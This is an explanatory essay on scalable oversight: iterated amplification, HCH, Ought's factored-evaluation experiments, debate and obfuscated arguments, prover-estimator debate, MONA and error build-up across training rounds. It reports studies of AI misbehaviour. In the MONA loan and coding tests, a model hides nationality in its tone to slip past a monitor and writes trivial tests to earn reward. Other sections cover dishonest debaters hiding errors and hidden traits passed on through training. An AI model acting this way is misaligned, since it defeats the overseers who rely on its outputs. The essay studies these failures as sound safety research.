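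The argument's weak point is its assumption that the ratio is finite at every step. Christiano himself thinks the ratio becomes infinite somewhere between humans and chimpanzees, and the argument gives no way to tell where. The argument also describes one person thinking continuously for two billion years, whereas each person in a delegation tree works only briefly and can pass on only what they can put in a message.

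Yudkowsky makes a related point in the critique that MIRI published. He imagines a Go-playing network whose moves improve somewhat the longer it runs. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, continues running the original from there, and repeats the process. If the original would eventually stop improving, this method only reaches the same level of play sooner. Christiano agrees that amplification cannot do better than letting a human think for arbitrarily long. He doesn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects that even people who each have little time will eventually converge on good enough answers.

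In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to make the threshold more precise with a property he calls ascription universality. Roughly, a question-answering system has this property if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. The property matters for safety as well as ability, because if a model uses a way of reasoning that works but that no team of humans can understand, its overseers may lack information the model is using and so may not recognise when its advice is harmful. Christiano believes that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH is universal in this sense.

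He has also described how the claim could fail. *Prize for probable problems* lists obstacles that he thinks might defeat his approach entirely, including the possibility that some important parts of thinking are too big to learn safely from a human but can't be safely divided either.

### Good people in a bad system

Even if the tree can answer any question, its answers may not reflect the intentions of the people in it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols. The room as a whole understands Chinese, but the person doesn't. Yudkowsky points out that this person could not express their own taste in restaurant orders, because they don't know which symbols are about food. Christiano had described people who live for a single day and route messages to each other without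 anyone knowing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

Yudkowsky's counterexample is a group of people who start the day knowing only arithmetic and can understand algebra by the end of it. He asks how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks. The method uses the curvature of the error in different directions without writing out the Hessian, the full table of second derivatives, which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. He chose this example because he knows of no everyday comparison that would explain the method well enough for people to use it in a design, whereas they can grasp a second derivative by thinking of acceleration.

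He argues that people who never understand the method are only operating a machine that does, so their good intentions can't guide it. He doesn't rule out that some arrangement of aligned people could be aligned, but he says this needs a further assumption, and he doesn't know which one Christiano wants to use.

Hubinger's proof illustrates his worry. Each person carries out one step of a computation without needing to know what it is for, so the tree would run a harmful program as accurately as a harmless one. The proof shows that weak HCH can do a great deal, but it gives no reason to expect H's values to guide what it does.

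Christiano replies that he thinks specific optimisation pressures make a system misaligned, and that he isn't relying on the idea that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". He plans to start with weak agents that are not doing problematic optimisation, combine them in a way that improves their abilities without introducing such optimisation, and repeat. He concedes that aligned agents can still carry out unaligned optimisation together, and that this would put the project "back to square one".

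Christiano and Yudkowsky both accept that a system of good people can be bad, but they disagree over whether people can build up great ability without running a process they don't understand. Christiano describes this as a disagreement about how far cognitive work can be decomposed. He hopes to settle it by experiment, using simple tasks on which they expect different results. He didn't propose testing Hessian-free optimisation itself, because developing new algorithms was far beyond machine learning at the time.

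Experiments can show whether people with little time and limited knowledge can solve a particular problem together, and whether any of them understood the solution. They can't show that people could solve every problem this way, because any experiment covers only a limited range of problems. They are also weak evidence about intentions, because a correct answer to a test question could come from a process that would cause harm when the stakes were higher. Researchers would also have to examine how the group reached its answer. Yudkowsky's remaining objections, about how much of a person's goodness an imperfect imitation would preserve, concern the trained model rather than the tree.

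### How much each person sees

HCH could be unsafe even though the people in it are well-meaning, reason in familiar ways and write in ordinary language that others can read. A worker might receive one short question, spend a few minutes on it, and never learn why anyone asked. The worker's good intentions help only if he can recognise when something is wrong.

At the opposite extreme, a team of safety researchers could write a lookup table in advance, listing every question that might arise, how to divide it, and how to combine the answers. They might manage 100 million questions. A computer could then look up each step, and the tree would need no people. Its safety would depend entirely on how well the team did its work. The table would also be very restrictive, since a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows a billion three-word messages.

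More practically, the team could write a manual for Bob to follow. He could then handle far more questions than any table could list. But he would still largely be a stand-in for the table, applying rules whose purpose he may not understand. If the system is safe, that is mostly because the team anticipated what could go wrong, and much less because of Bob's good character.

This weakens one of amplification's original attractions, that researchers would not have to foresee and solve every problem of reasoning before building the system. Bob still has some advantages over a table. For example, he can notice a typing error and answer the question the sender meant to ask. But the less he sees, the fewer such mistakes he can catch.

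There are good reasons to show Bob little. Short messages are easier to inspect and leave less room for text that manipulates him. There are also fewer situations to test, and a model can learn to imitate his replies from fewer examples. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano hopes that a large group can answer a complex query by breaking it into simpler pieces, and so be harder to attack than any one member. Showing Bob more would help him understand what his work is for, but would reduce this protection.

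How much the judge needs to see depends on the task. Irving and colleagues describe a judge who knows basic mathematics but no category theory. The debaters agree that every free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are each unique. The judge can conclude that the free functor is unique without knowing what a functor or an adjoint is. In theory, debate can still settle any question in PSPACE when judges see only a few consecutive statements at a time, although Irving and colleagues suspect that real people would judge less well that way.

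Both cases work because each step can be checked separately. But a plan may be harmful even if none of its steps is harmful on its own. One person might approve a purchase of chemicals, another might approve a delivery route, and a third might approve the use of an empty building, and each could answer their own question correctly.

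## Can hard questions be divided among people who each see only a part?

Amplification assumes that people can divide hard questions into pieces that someone with little context can handle. Researchers call this idea factored cognition. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested it with human participants to learn when a group can complete a complex intellectual task if each member has only minimal context (Evans, 2020, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*). The 2018 algorithmic tasks left that question open because a program did all the dividing.

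A group can divide the work of producing an answer or the work of evaluating one. Suppose the question is again whether a 900-page contract contradicts itself. To produce the answer, the group has to find two conflicting clauses even though nobody reads the whole contract. To evaluate an answer, the group needs a lawyer who has read all of it. If the lawyer claims that a clause on page 12 conflicts with one on page 700, a judge can check this by reading those two pages. But a claim that there is no contradiction is much harder to check, because a conflict could be in any of the contract's 404,550 pairs of pages.

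### Sharing the work of an answer

Ought's relay experiments tested whether people could solve a problem by taking short turns. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually take a computer program to solve. The first participant worked on a problem for a few minutes and wrote notes in a shared document. The next participant read the notes, worked for a few more minutes, and passed the document on.

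One participant reported that this mostly failed. People spent their turns trying to understand the notes, repeated each other's work, and made little cumulative progress. Eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in a single turn.

A researcher who was fairly hopeful about amplification had predicted much of this. He guessed that a problem he could solve alone in about five hours would take a relay more than 250 hours, or 1,500 ten-minute turns. On an easier problem, he thought the fifth person might well ignore the first four and work out the answer alone. He would have been much more optimistic about half-hour turns, so the failure may be due more to the very short turns than to dividing work in general. In a delegation tree, unlike a relay, people can ask a narrow question and get an answer without handing over the whole problem.

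The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks anyone who has worked in a company should have expected this result. He made his case in a 2022 critique that he described as one-sided. In one of his examples, a business owner knows what they want from a contract and a lawyer knows contract law, but together they usually produce a worse contract than an owner who also knew the law would. Product designers and software engineers have the same problem. People have long had strong financial reasons to solve such problems, and Wentworth infers from their failure that no general solution is close.

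He accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide work well, and he is more hopeful about mathematics. But people in a delegation tree also have to divide the subquestions, and then divide the results again. A single subquestion they can't divide may be enough to spoil the final answer.

An engineer who agreed with him explained why large technical projects are hard to divide. On his projects, the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm, and only someone who understood both could see that. Ten people could design a better device than one, but only because they constantly explained things to each other. He expected that a hundred people, each with a tenth of the time, would fail completely.

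Defenders of amplification reply that copies, unlike the staff of an office, all share one goal. Wentworth answers that most people in real bureaucracies are also trying to help, and that small companies whose staff largely agree still have serious coordination problems. People who share a goal may still not know how much their requests burden others. For example, members of one household trusted each other completely about covid exposure but still spent hours each week negotiating rules. They saved most of that effort by charging each other a fixed price per unit of risk.

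Another reply is that developers only need to work out a good way of collaborating once, because every copy can then follow it, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth finds this more convincing, and thinks researchers should be testing such methods on people now. Defenders also point to the size of the tree. With two subquestions per person, a hundred rounds would approximate a tree with about 2¹⁰⁰ members, and they expect it to have strategies that no human organisation could use. Wentworth finds this less convincing because he sees no sign that bureaucracies have fewer problems as they grow.

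Wentworth also thinks that making the tree very large creates a danger. Suppose someone far down the tree ignores their question and writes that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, people at each level may pass it up. A very large tree will produce many such messages, and the ones that reach the top will be those that people find hardest to resist, whether or not they are true. This could happen even if everyone means well. Regular experiments would expose some of the false messages, and he would be more optimistic about a tree whose members could run them.

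The comparison with offices leaves out training, however. An employee can't absorb everything ten colleagues know, but distillation may let the next model handle larger pieces of a problem in one step. The loop could therefore succeed even if people can't divide a problem into pieces that each take a few minutes, as long as each round improves on the last and the overseer can recognise the improvement.

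### Checking an argument one step at a time

In 2019 Ought switched from dividing up the task of answering questions to dividing up the task of evaluating expert work. By October, more than 60 participants were spending over 150 hours a week on the new experiments. In a typical one, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of an album but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed different answers. One was honest and the other tried to mislead the judge, though neither could misquote the review.

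The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Each question and the experts' two answers to it went to a new judge, who worked under the same limits and could ask further questions. The process ended when a judge chose without asking anything.

For the results it published in January 2020, Ought used a simpler design in which experts wrote the whole argument beforehand. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and made a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, whether or not it was true. A second expert added quotations that undermined each step.

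Each judge saw one step, such as a subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and rated how likely the subclaim was to be true. At least four people rated each step, and Ought counted the step as valid if a chosen percentile of their ratings was above a cut-off. A claim passed only if every step in its argument was valid.

The experiment covered 51 reviews and produced 2,722 judgements. Ought compared three versions of each argument: the claim alone (depth 0), the claim with quotations (depth 1), and the claim with subclaims that had their own quotations (depth 2). At depth 0, judges were at chance, with a median rating of 50% for true and false claims alike. When they had to choose between true and false, they got 20 of the 51 claims right, so they could not have guessed the answers from general knowledge of films.

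The table gives the results for the percentile and cut-off that accepted the largest number of true claims at each depth, provided at least 80% of accepted claims were true. Two arguments had too few judgements to count at depth 2.

| Version | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Depth 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
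| Depth 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Dividing the evaluation caught some bad arguments. But someone who rejected every claim would have been right 51% of the time, and more than half of the true claims failed at depth 2. Ought also chose the percentiles and cut-offs after seeing the data. With the 25th percentile and a cut-off of 50%, accuracy at depth 2 fell to 59%, and with the median and a cut-off of 75%, it fell to 55%. The results depended so much on these choices because judges disagreed widely about the same step. Judges also tended to believe what they read, and on average rated even false claims above 50%.

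Ought examined the mistakes made under the 50% cut-off. In eight of the nine false claims that passed, judges had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing. One of the false claims was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults. The evidence for this, such as one of them having finished college, was scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and the second expert could not fit it into a 200-character rebuttal.

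In another case, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film had a political message and that the reviewer was glad the film was spreading, but the reviewer was pleased about its artistic view of history. No quotation could show the gap between the subclaims and the conclusion, because the fault was in what the argument left out.

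Of the 12 true claims that failed, eight failed partly because the experts made mistakes in writing the argument. Others depended on the overall effect of a passage. In one review, a whole paragraph made it clear that the critic liked the film, although no single sentence did.

Ought lists several reasons for caution. The same employees wrote the claims and the supporting arguments, knew the purpose of the experiment, and had instructions to pick claims that suited depth 2. Some participants judged more than one step of the same argument. Some judges at depth 2 could read 600 characters instead of 400. Even with this advantage, the experiment didn't establish that depth 2 was better than depth 1. This matters most for amplification, because amplification needs extra levels to keep extending what people can judge.

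Wei Dai later commented on Evans's post, calling the results not very conclusive and asking whether they were Ought's last on the subject, because he could find nothing newer. *Ought*, an index of posts about the organisation, lists a write-up of the relay experiments from July 2020. By the end of that year, the posts it lists were about a research assistant based on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model.

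### Language models as the workers

In 2019, Ought had already built a system that used GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, to break up questions such as which of Ernest Rutherford's schools was founded last. The system searched Google for the pieces, combined what it found, and answered about 30% of the questions correctly.

The research group EleutherAI ran a more controlled test with GPT-3. The model had to evaluate expressions with nested brackets, such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. In one condition, it first saw ten examples with every intermediate step written out. In the other, the examples gave only the problem and the answer.

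| Levels of nesting | Accuracy with steps | Accuracy without steps | Badly formed responses with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4% | 15.4% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 4.4% | 25.8% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 1.6% | 46.3% |

Working in steps helped at every level. Extra computation alone doesn't explain this, because adding blank space to give GPT-3 an equally long text to process made its direct answers slightly worse. If each level had carried the same risk of error as the first, accuracy would have dropped from 66% to 44% and then 29%, but it fell faster than that. Longer expressions also made the individual steps harder, and GPT-3 increasingly lost track of the brackets.

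When each problem branched into several subproblems, accuracy fell from 22.0% at one level to 5.7% at two and 0.9% at three. GPT-3 did both the splitting and the recombining. One of the prompts for recombining contained errors that may have lowered these scores, including an example that gave a value as 5 and then used 44.

GPT-3 did no better than chance on MathQA, a set of word problems with five possible answers each. It scored 22.5% with two steps, while guessing gives 20%. EleutherAI suggests that the worked solutions left out the hard part, which was deciding what to calculate. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so these scores don't show what current models can do. Still, a model may be able to follow a division of a problem that someone shows it without being able to find one itself.

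*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu et al., 2021) avoided this difficulty by fixing the division in advance. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a novel, then to summarise those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. People could judge each piece quickly without reading the book. The results were sensible overall but matched the quality of human-written summaries for only about 5% of books. Dividing a novel by position can also leave important details out of the summaries, because someone summarising chapter two can't know that a minor detail will explain the ending.

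In Ought's later method, researchers divided the questions themselves and improved the division by trial and error. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert and colleagues (2023) describe looking through the record of a program's calls to a language model, finding the step that fails, and dividing or rewriting it. This raised accuracy from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo used in a medical trial, from 53% to 70% at assessing whether participants kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% at answering questions about research papers. The researchers could tell when a division had failed by comparing the program's answers with known ones, which nobody has for the questions amplification is meant to answer.

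### Errors that nobody can find

In all these tests, a person who looked at the right step could see what was wrong with it. Debate relies on an opponent to point the judge to that step. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested this with human debaters and judges on physics problems. They found ways to counter several dishonest tactics. For instance, a debater could no longer use a word in one sense and later claim to have meant another, because the opponent could question a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. But they found no solution to what they call obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that neither debater can locate, even though both know the conclusion is false.

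Their physics problems involved an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In one of the debates, the dishonest debater defended the answer "It speeds up" with two subquestions. Answering yes to both implied the conclusion, and each answer rested on further subquestions. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but could not tell which half of the argument contained the mistake. In the debate about the ball, the honest debater ended up doubting every part equally, like anyone who knew only that the conclusion was false. Going through every step seemed to be the only way to find the error.

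Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct such arguments. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater argues that this claim is true and that it implies their answer, then defends both statements in the same way.

Logic shows why the error becomes so hard to find. To defend a false statement F, choose a statement A that nobody can check and that is 50% likely to be true. Then assert:

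1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater can split the false statement in the same way, again leaving exactly one false part. After ten rounds of splitting every statement, the argument has 1,024 steps, one of which is false. A judge who checks one step at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

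A related example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. A quick test shows that it has factors other than 1 and itself, without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater who claims that it has no such factors can split the claim into two parts, that there are none below some number b and that there are none above b. An honest opponent knows that at least one part is false, but reliably choosing a false part at each split would mean factorising the number.

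The honest debater in this example could explain why the quick test is easier to verify than the search for factors. Barnes and Christiano think that real cases will often lack such a visible difference. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, which lets a dishonest opponent say that there must be an error somewhere. About 30 steps covered less than half of one of their honest physics arguments, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step for the honest side to win. If a judge is 96% sure of each of 30 independent steps, the chance that all of them are right is only 29%. Even at 99%, it is 74%.

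Writing out the complete argument would expose the error. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version people can check may be far too long to write, even if the AI system's own reasoning is short, so debaters explore only part of it. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate would work for any conclusion with an argument that people can follow step by step, however long. They now think that judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search, or if it would still hold with several errors in it. In complexity theory, limiting the debaters' computing power reduces the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, which roughly covers problems with a proof short enough to write out and check.

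Barnes and Christiano believe the problem may also seriously limit iterated amplification, which Barnes described as closely related to debate in an interview with AXRP (2021). In amplification, the problem can arise without anyone trying to deceive. Suppose H asks whether RSA-2048 has factors and divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges. X can't find factors of numbers this large, but it has learned that a given range rarely contains one, so it answers "no" for every range. At least 998 of these answers are correct, because the number is the product of two primes. H reasons correctly from the answers but reaches the false conclusion that RSA-2048 has no factors.

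The split was valid, H combined the answers correctly, and nearly every subanswer was true, so someone who checked a few of them would probably find nothing wrong. Distillation would then train the next model on the wrong answer. X might even have answered correctly using the quick test, in which case amplification made the answer worse. H should have avoided subquestions that X couldn't reliably answer, but a bad division can look just like a good one unless someone works through the entire tree.

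### Prover-estimator debate

An honest debater might not need to find the error if being suitably uncertain about its location were enough. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) builds a form of debate on this idea. One AI system, the prover (Alice), answers a question and divides the answer into subclaims. The other, the estimator (Bob), estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, and Alice has to show that these probabilities are wrong.

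The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob gives his probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out whether it makes the current claim true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
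5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2. At the lowest level, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims that must all be true for her main claim to hold, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of zero and each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. These numbers are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. She then picks a subclaim for a human to judge. If she says that Bob's 90% probability for it is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so her average gain is zero. It is also zero if she says that 90% is too high. She can gain on average only if she knows more than Bob about where the error is.

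Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works in general. For any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can give probabilities that she can't tell from the truth on average, using only moderately more computation than she does. A dishonest Alice therefore can't gain by hiding an error that she couldn't find herself.

An honest Alice must also be able to win, which requires her argument to be stable. This means that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρε, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10. If 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, ten of those 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is only 4 despite the larger number of studies. The earlier preprint's definition of stability made its main theorem wrong, and the July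 2026 version corrects this.

Without stability, Bob could be badly wrong about the main claim while being only slightly wrong about each subclaim, and so receive only a small penalty. The protocol also multiplies the rewards by ρ at each level, so that Alice's gain from finally catching Bob outweighs her earlier losses. With d levels, an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, while a dishonest one can expect less. Training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to detect the difference. For five levels, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if it is 10.

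The theorem also requires Alice to know the answer to every subclaim her argument raises. If she doesn't, or if her argument is unstable, she may lose even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer error, because their protocol can't distinguish true arguments of this type from false ones. The protocol therefore prevents obfuscated arguments from winning, but it can also reject honest arguments that resemble them. Barnes and Christiano had posed the problem of telling the two apart.

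Bob also has to consider every combination of subclaims, and each additional subclaim multiplies the bound on his computation by more than eight. This limits how many independent pieces of evidence a single step can use, although such evidence makes arguments stable. The proof constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that he exists but doesn't provide a way to train him. For training, the paper recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces a strong opponent. Bob needs abilities similar to Alice's, since the proof lets him draw on her strategies.

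The guarantee applies to average rewards over many questions, so judges may still be wrong about a particular one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if human judges make systematic errors or if debaters hide information in the subclaims. For instance, if judges tend to believe cheerful claims, Alice can choose subclaims that exploit this, and Bob will lose if he gives accurate probabilities.

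How much prover-estimator debate can achieve depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which is unknown. Conclusions that rest on many independent observations are good candidates, but a mathematical proof can fail because of one wrong step. For proofs, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and keeping debate for less precise claims.

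## Training the next model, and how errors build up over rounds

The next model can learn the wrong thing even from an amplified person's correct answers. Developers can train the model to copy the person's answers, to earn high scores from the person, or to take individual steps that the person approves of. Each method tends to produce its own kind of mistake, and the next round starts with a model that already makes those mistakes.

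### Copying answers or earning rewards

In the 2018 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, X learned by copying the answers that H and X had produced together. Training scored X's answers only by how close they were to these, so winning H's mistaken approval did not improve X's score. But a copy can at best match the system it copies, and it has to use some of its capacity on details that don't matter, such as wording.

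With a learned reward, X writes its own answers and the amplified person scores them, usually through a reward model. X can then produce better answers than any the amplified person would have written, because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one.

But a learned reward is still a proxy, so X can exploit the judge's mistakes. Suppose the amplified person slightly overrates transit plans that contain a lot of charts. A model trained to copy the amplified person will include about as many charts as that person would, but a model trained on the score will keep adding charts as long as the score rises, even if they crowd out the bus routes.

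*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that training against a fixed reward model almost always raises the score the reward model gives, but the outputs improve by people's real preferences only for a while and then often get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Amplification should delay the decline by providing a better judge. It can prevent the decline only if the judge makes no mistakes that X can find, and X gets better at finding them every round.

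### Approving each step in advance

When a task takes several steps, ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action for rewards that arrive later, so a model can learn an early action whose only use is to make a later evaluation easier to pass. *MONA*, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), proposes a training method that removes this incentive.

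At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose the action that maximises

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …,

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, which is at most 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA trains the model to maximise only

rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The optimisation is short-sighted, or "myopic", and the foresight comes from the overseer, who judges the action without seeing how it turns out. A model can still learn long plans this way, but only if the overseer can see why each step is useful.

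Farquhar and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind with Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older language model. In one test, the model reviewed invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the rewrite. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

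With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to pass on the nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but said identical finances needed "careful consideration" when the teacher was English. Its score rose above the maximum possible without knowing the nationality, and fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality. The MONA model scored close to that maximum, and changing the nationality had little effect on its score. Both models received the same rewards, but ordinary reinforcement learning also gave the rewrite credit for the final decision, and MONA did not.

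The monitor may have had little to do with the hidden signals. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still hid the nationality in its tone. They think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

In a test with programming tasks, a model wrote ten test cases and then code that had to pass them. The researchers had told it to program badly so that training would have something to improve. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial test cases, which poor code could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

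The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In a variant of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a frozen model made from the rewrite. The hidden signals came back, because a rewrite that helped the frozen model predict the nationality received more approval. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step looks sensible to the overseer, not on what happens afterwards.

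An amplified overseer could break this rule without noticing. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who asks a prediction market how useful a rewrite will be. Traders spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, so the overseer approves a trick he doesn't know about. Someone who asks copies of X whether a step will lead to a good score could make the same mistake. It would be safer to ask X to explain how the step helps and approve it only if the explanation makes sense.

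MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming test, the model could have looked up the expected outputs and written code that returned them. Training can also reward the model for making its current step look better to the overseer than it is.

The method also limits the model's ability, because it rules out good plans that the overseer can't understand. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol baffled experts before they recognized it as brilliant, and an overseer who judged moves in advance would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' cheating.

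### The induction argument

Whichever training method developers choose, it has to work many times in a row. The argument that it could is an induction:

1. H has good intentions, and the starting model X₀ is too weak to do serious harm.
2. If Xₙ is trustworthy, then H working with copies of Xₙ is also trustworthy, and is more capable than the next model, Xₙ₊₁.
3. If a trustworthy and more capable overseer trains Xₙ₊₁, then Xₙ₊₁ is trustworthy.
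4. Every later model is therefore trustworthy.

The feedback loop is attractive because developers never have to align a system much more capable than the best one they have already aligned. Christiano expects this to be possible because training raises a model's ability gradually.

The dispute over whether good people can form a bad system concerns step 2. Step 3, which concerns training, has to hold almost exactly, because small losses of trustworthiness can add up over rounds. Even if each model is nearly as trustworthy as the one before, the twentieth could be untrustworthy.

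In the critique that MIRI published, Yudkowsky accepts that an exact copy of a good person would be as good as that person. He considers this the most interesting idea in the scheme, because a system trained to maximise the person's approval has no such guarantee. But he objects that real copies are inexact, and that their safety depends on how they differ from the original. He would feel fairly safe with a copy that behaved exactly like Christiano but was slightly less intelligent. If we knew only that people couldn't tell the copy from a human, however, it might do any kind of harm that people can't detect.

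He also argues that imitating someone is usually harder than outperforming them. It would be harder to build a Go program whose play a scholar couldn't tell from that of the nineteenth-century master Shusaku than to build one that beat him. A person is much more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper.

An AI system that copied people well enough to preserve their good judgement would already be very powerful, and developers would need a reason to trust it before the loop could provide one. Later rounds also copy groups of copies, so a person's goodness would have to survive several layers of imitation. Christiano's answer to the first problem is that the initial model can be weaker than a person, and that a more powerful one is needed only after the loop has produced better overseers.

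### X and only X

Suppose a developer wants a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and does nothing else. It is easy to test whether a program solves the cube. But Yudkowsky imagines one that also manipulates the computer's memory to transmit mobile phone signals. This program would pass every test of cube-solving, and no simple score can measure the absence of every possible unwanted behavior.

A careless team can train on the test for X and move on without solving the further problems that a careful team would have to solve first. Yudkowsky thinks such problems could easily add two years to a project. An exact copy of a person would avoid these problems, because it would build a hidden transmitter only if the person would.

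Christiano agrees, but he doesn't think exact imitation is plausible and doesn't rely on it. As he describes the problem, reinforcement learning selects a system only for X, but the resulting system may pursue Y. He hopes to deal with this through informed oversight and worst-case reliability.

Informed oversight means that the overseer can find out why a model produced an output. The overseer is more capable than the model and has some access to its internal computation, for example through a second model that shares the first model's weights and learns to explain the first model's behavior. If a model had designed the cube program to transmit signals, the overseer should be able to discover this even though the program passed its tests.

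Worst-case reliability concerns how the model behaves in situations that rarely or never come up in training. Developers would look for inputs especially likely to make the model behave badly, prove that it won't behave badly, or understand its internal workings well enough to see why it won't.

If both worked, the copies could be quite poor. Christiano expects that they would "mess up all over the place" without working towards anything harmful. Amplification would then have to get competent answers out of incompetent copies.

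He concedes that both problems are hard, and that he needs to solve them in addition to making amplification work. If someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would largely give up hope for the approach. He adds that other approaches to alignment face the same problems, so these problems are a weak reason to prefer another approach.

One idea he had discussed with Yudkowsky was to train about a million different predictors of human behaviour and ask a real person whenever they disagreed. Yudkowsky estimated how much this would cost. Suppose a dishonest predictor gives harmful messages a total probability of only one in a million. Each comparison with a real person then reduces its odds against an honest predictor by a factor of 0.999999, and

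0.999999^7,000,000 ≈ e⁻⁷ ≈ 1/1,100.

It would therefore take about seven million samples to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 against the dishonest predictor, and each sample would be a full day of somebody's thinking. Christiano guessed that a small, fixed number of samples per bad predictor would be enough, but he had become pessimistic about large collections of predictors for other reasons. He agreed that nobody could use a method that ran a million times slower than its competitors, and he thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom it.

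### Whether errors add up or level off

The induction treats a model as either trustworthy or not, but a model could also become slightly less trustworthy each round. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each round spoils 2% of whatever the model still does as H would want, independently of earlier losses. After n rounds, a share of 0.98ⁿ remains, which is about 67% after 20 rounds.

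Now suppose that each round also corrects a quarter of the existing errors before it adds new ones. If eₙ is the share of the model's behaviour that is wrong after n rounds, then

eₙ₊₁ = 0.75eₙ + 0.02(1 − 0.75eₙ).

The share stops growing when eₙ₊₁ equals eₙ. This happens at 0.02/0.265, or just under 8%.

| Rounds | Errors if nothing is corrected | Errors if each round corrects a quarter |
|---|---|---|
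| 5 | 10% | 6% |
| 10 | 18% | 7% |
| 20 | 33% | 8% |
| 50 | 64% | 8% |

The two cases differ in whether a later overseer can recognise errors that an earlier overseer let through. Some errors may be invisible to every overseer, for instance because all the assistants share the same misconception. If one new error in five is like this, such errors would spread to about another 0.4% of the model's behaviour each round, however well the overseers correct the rest. By themselves they would affect nearly 8% of its behaviour after 20 rounds and 18% after 50. A model that helped people find its mistakes would raise the correction rate, if it could recognise those mistakes itself.

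The percentages also don't show how serious each error is. A model that hides a transmitter in 8% of its programs is far more dangerous than one that gets 8% of its arithmetic wrong.

Copying can pass on errors that leave no visible trace in the answers. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They took a language model with a strong preference for owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained another model on those numbers. The second model came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. The effect appeared when both models started as copies of the same model, and largely disappeared when they started from different ones.

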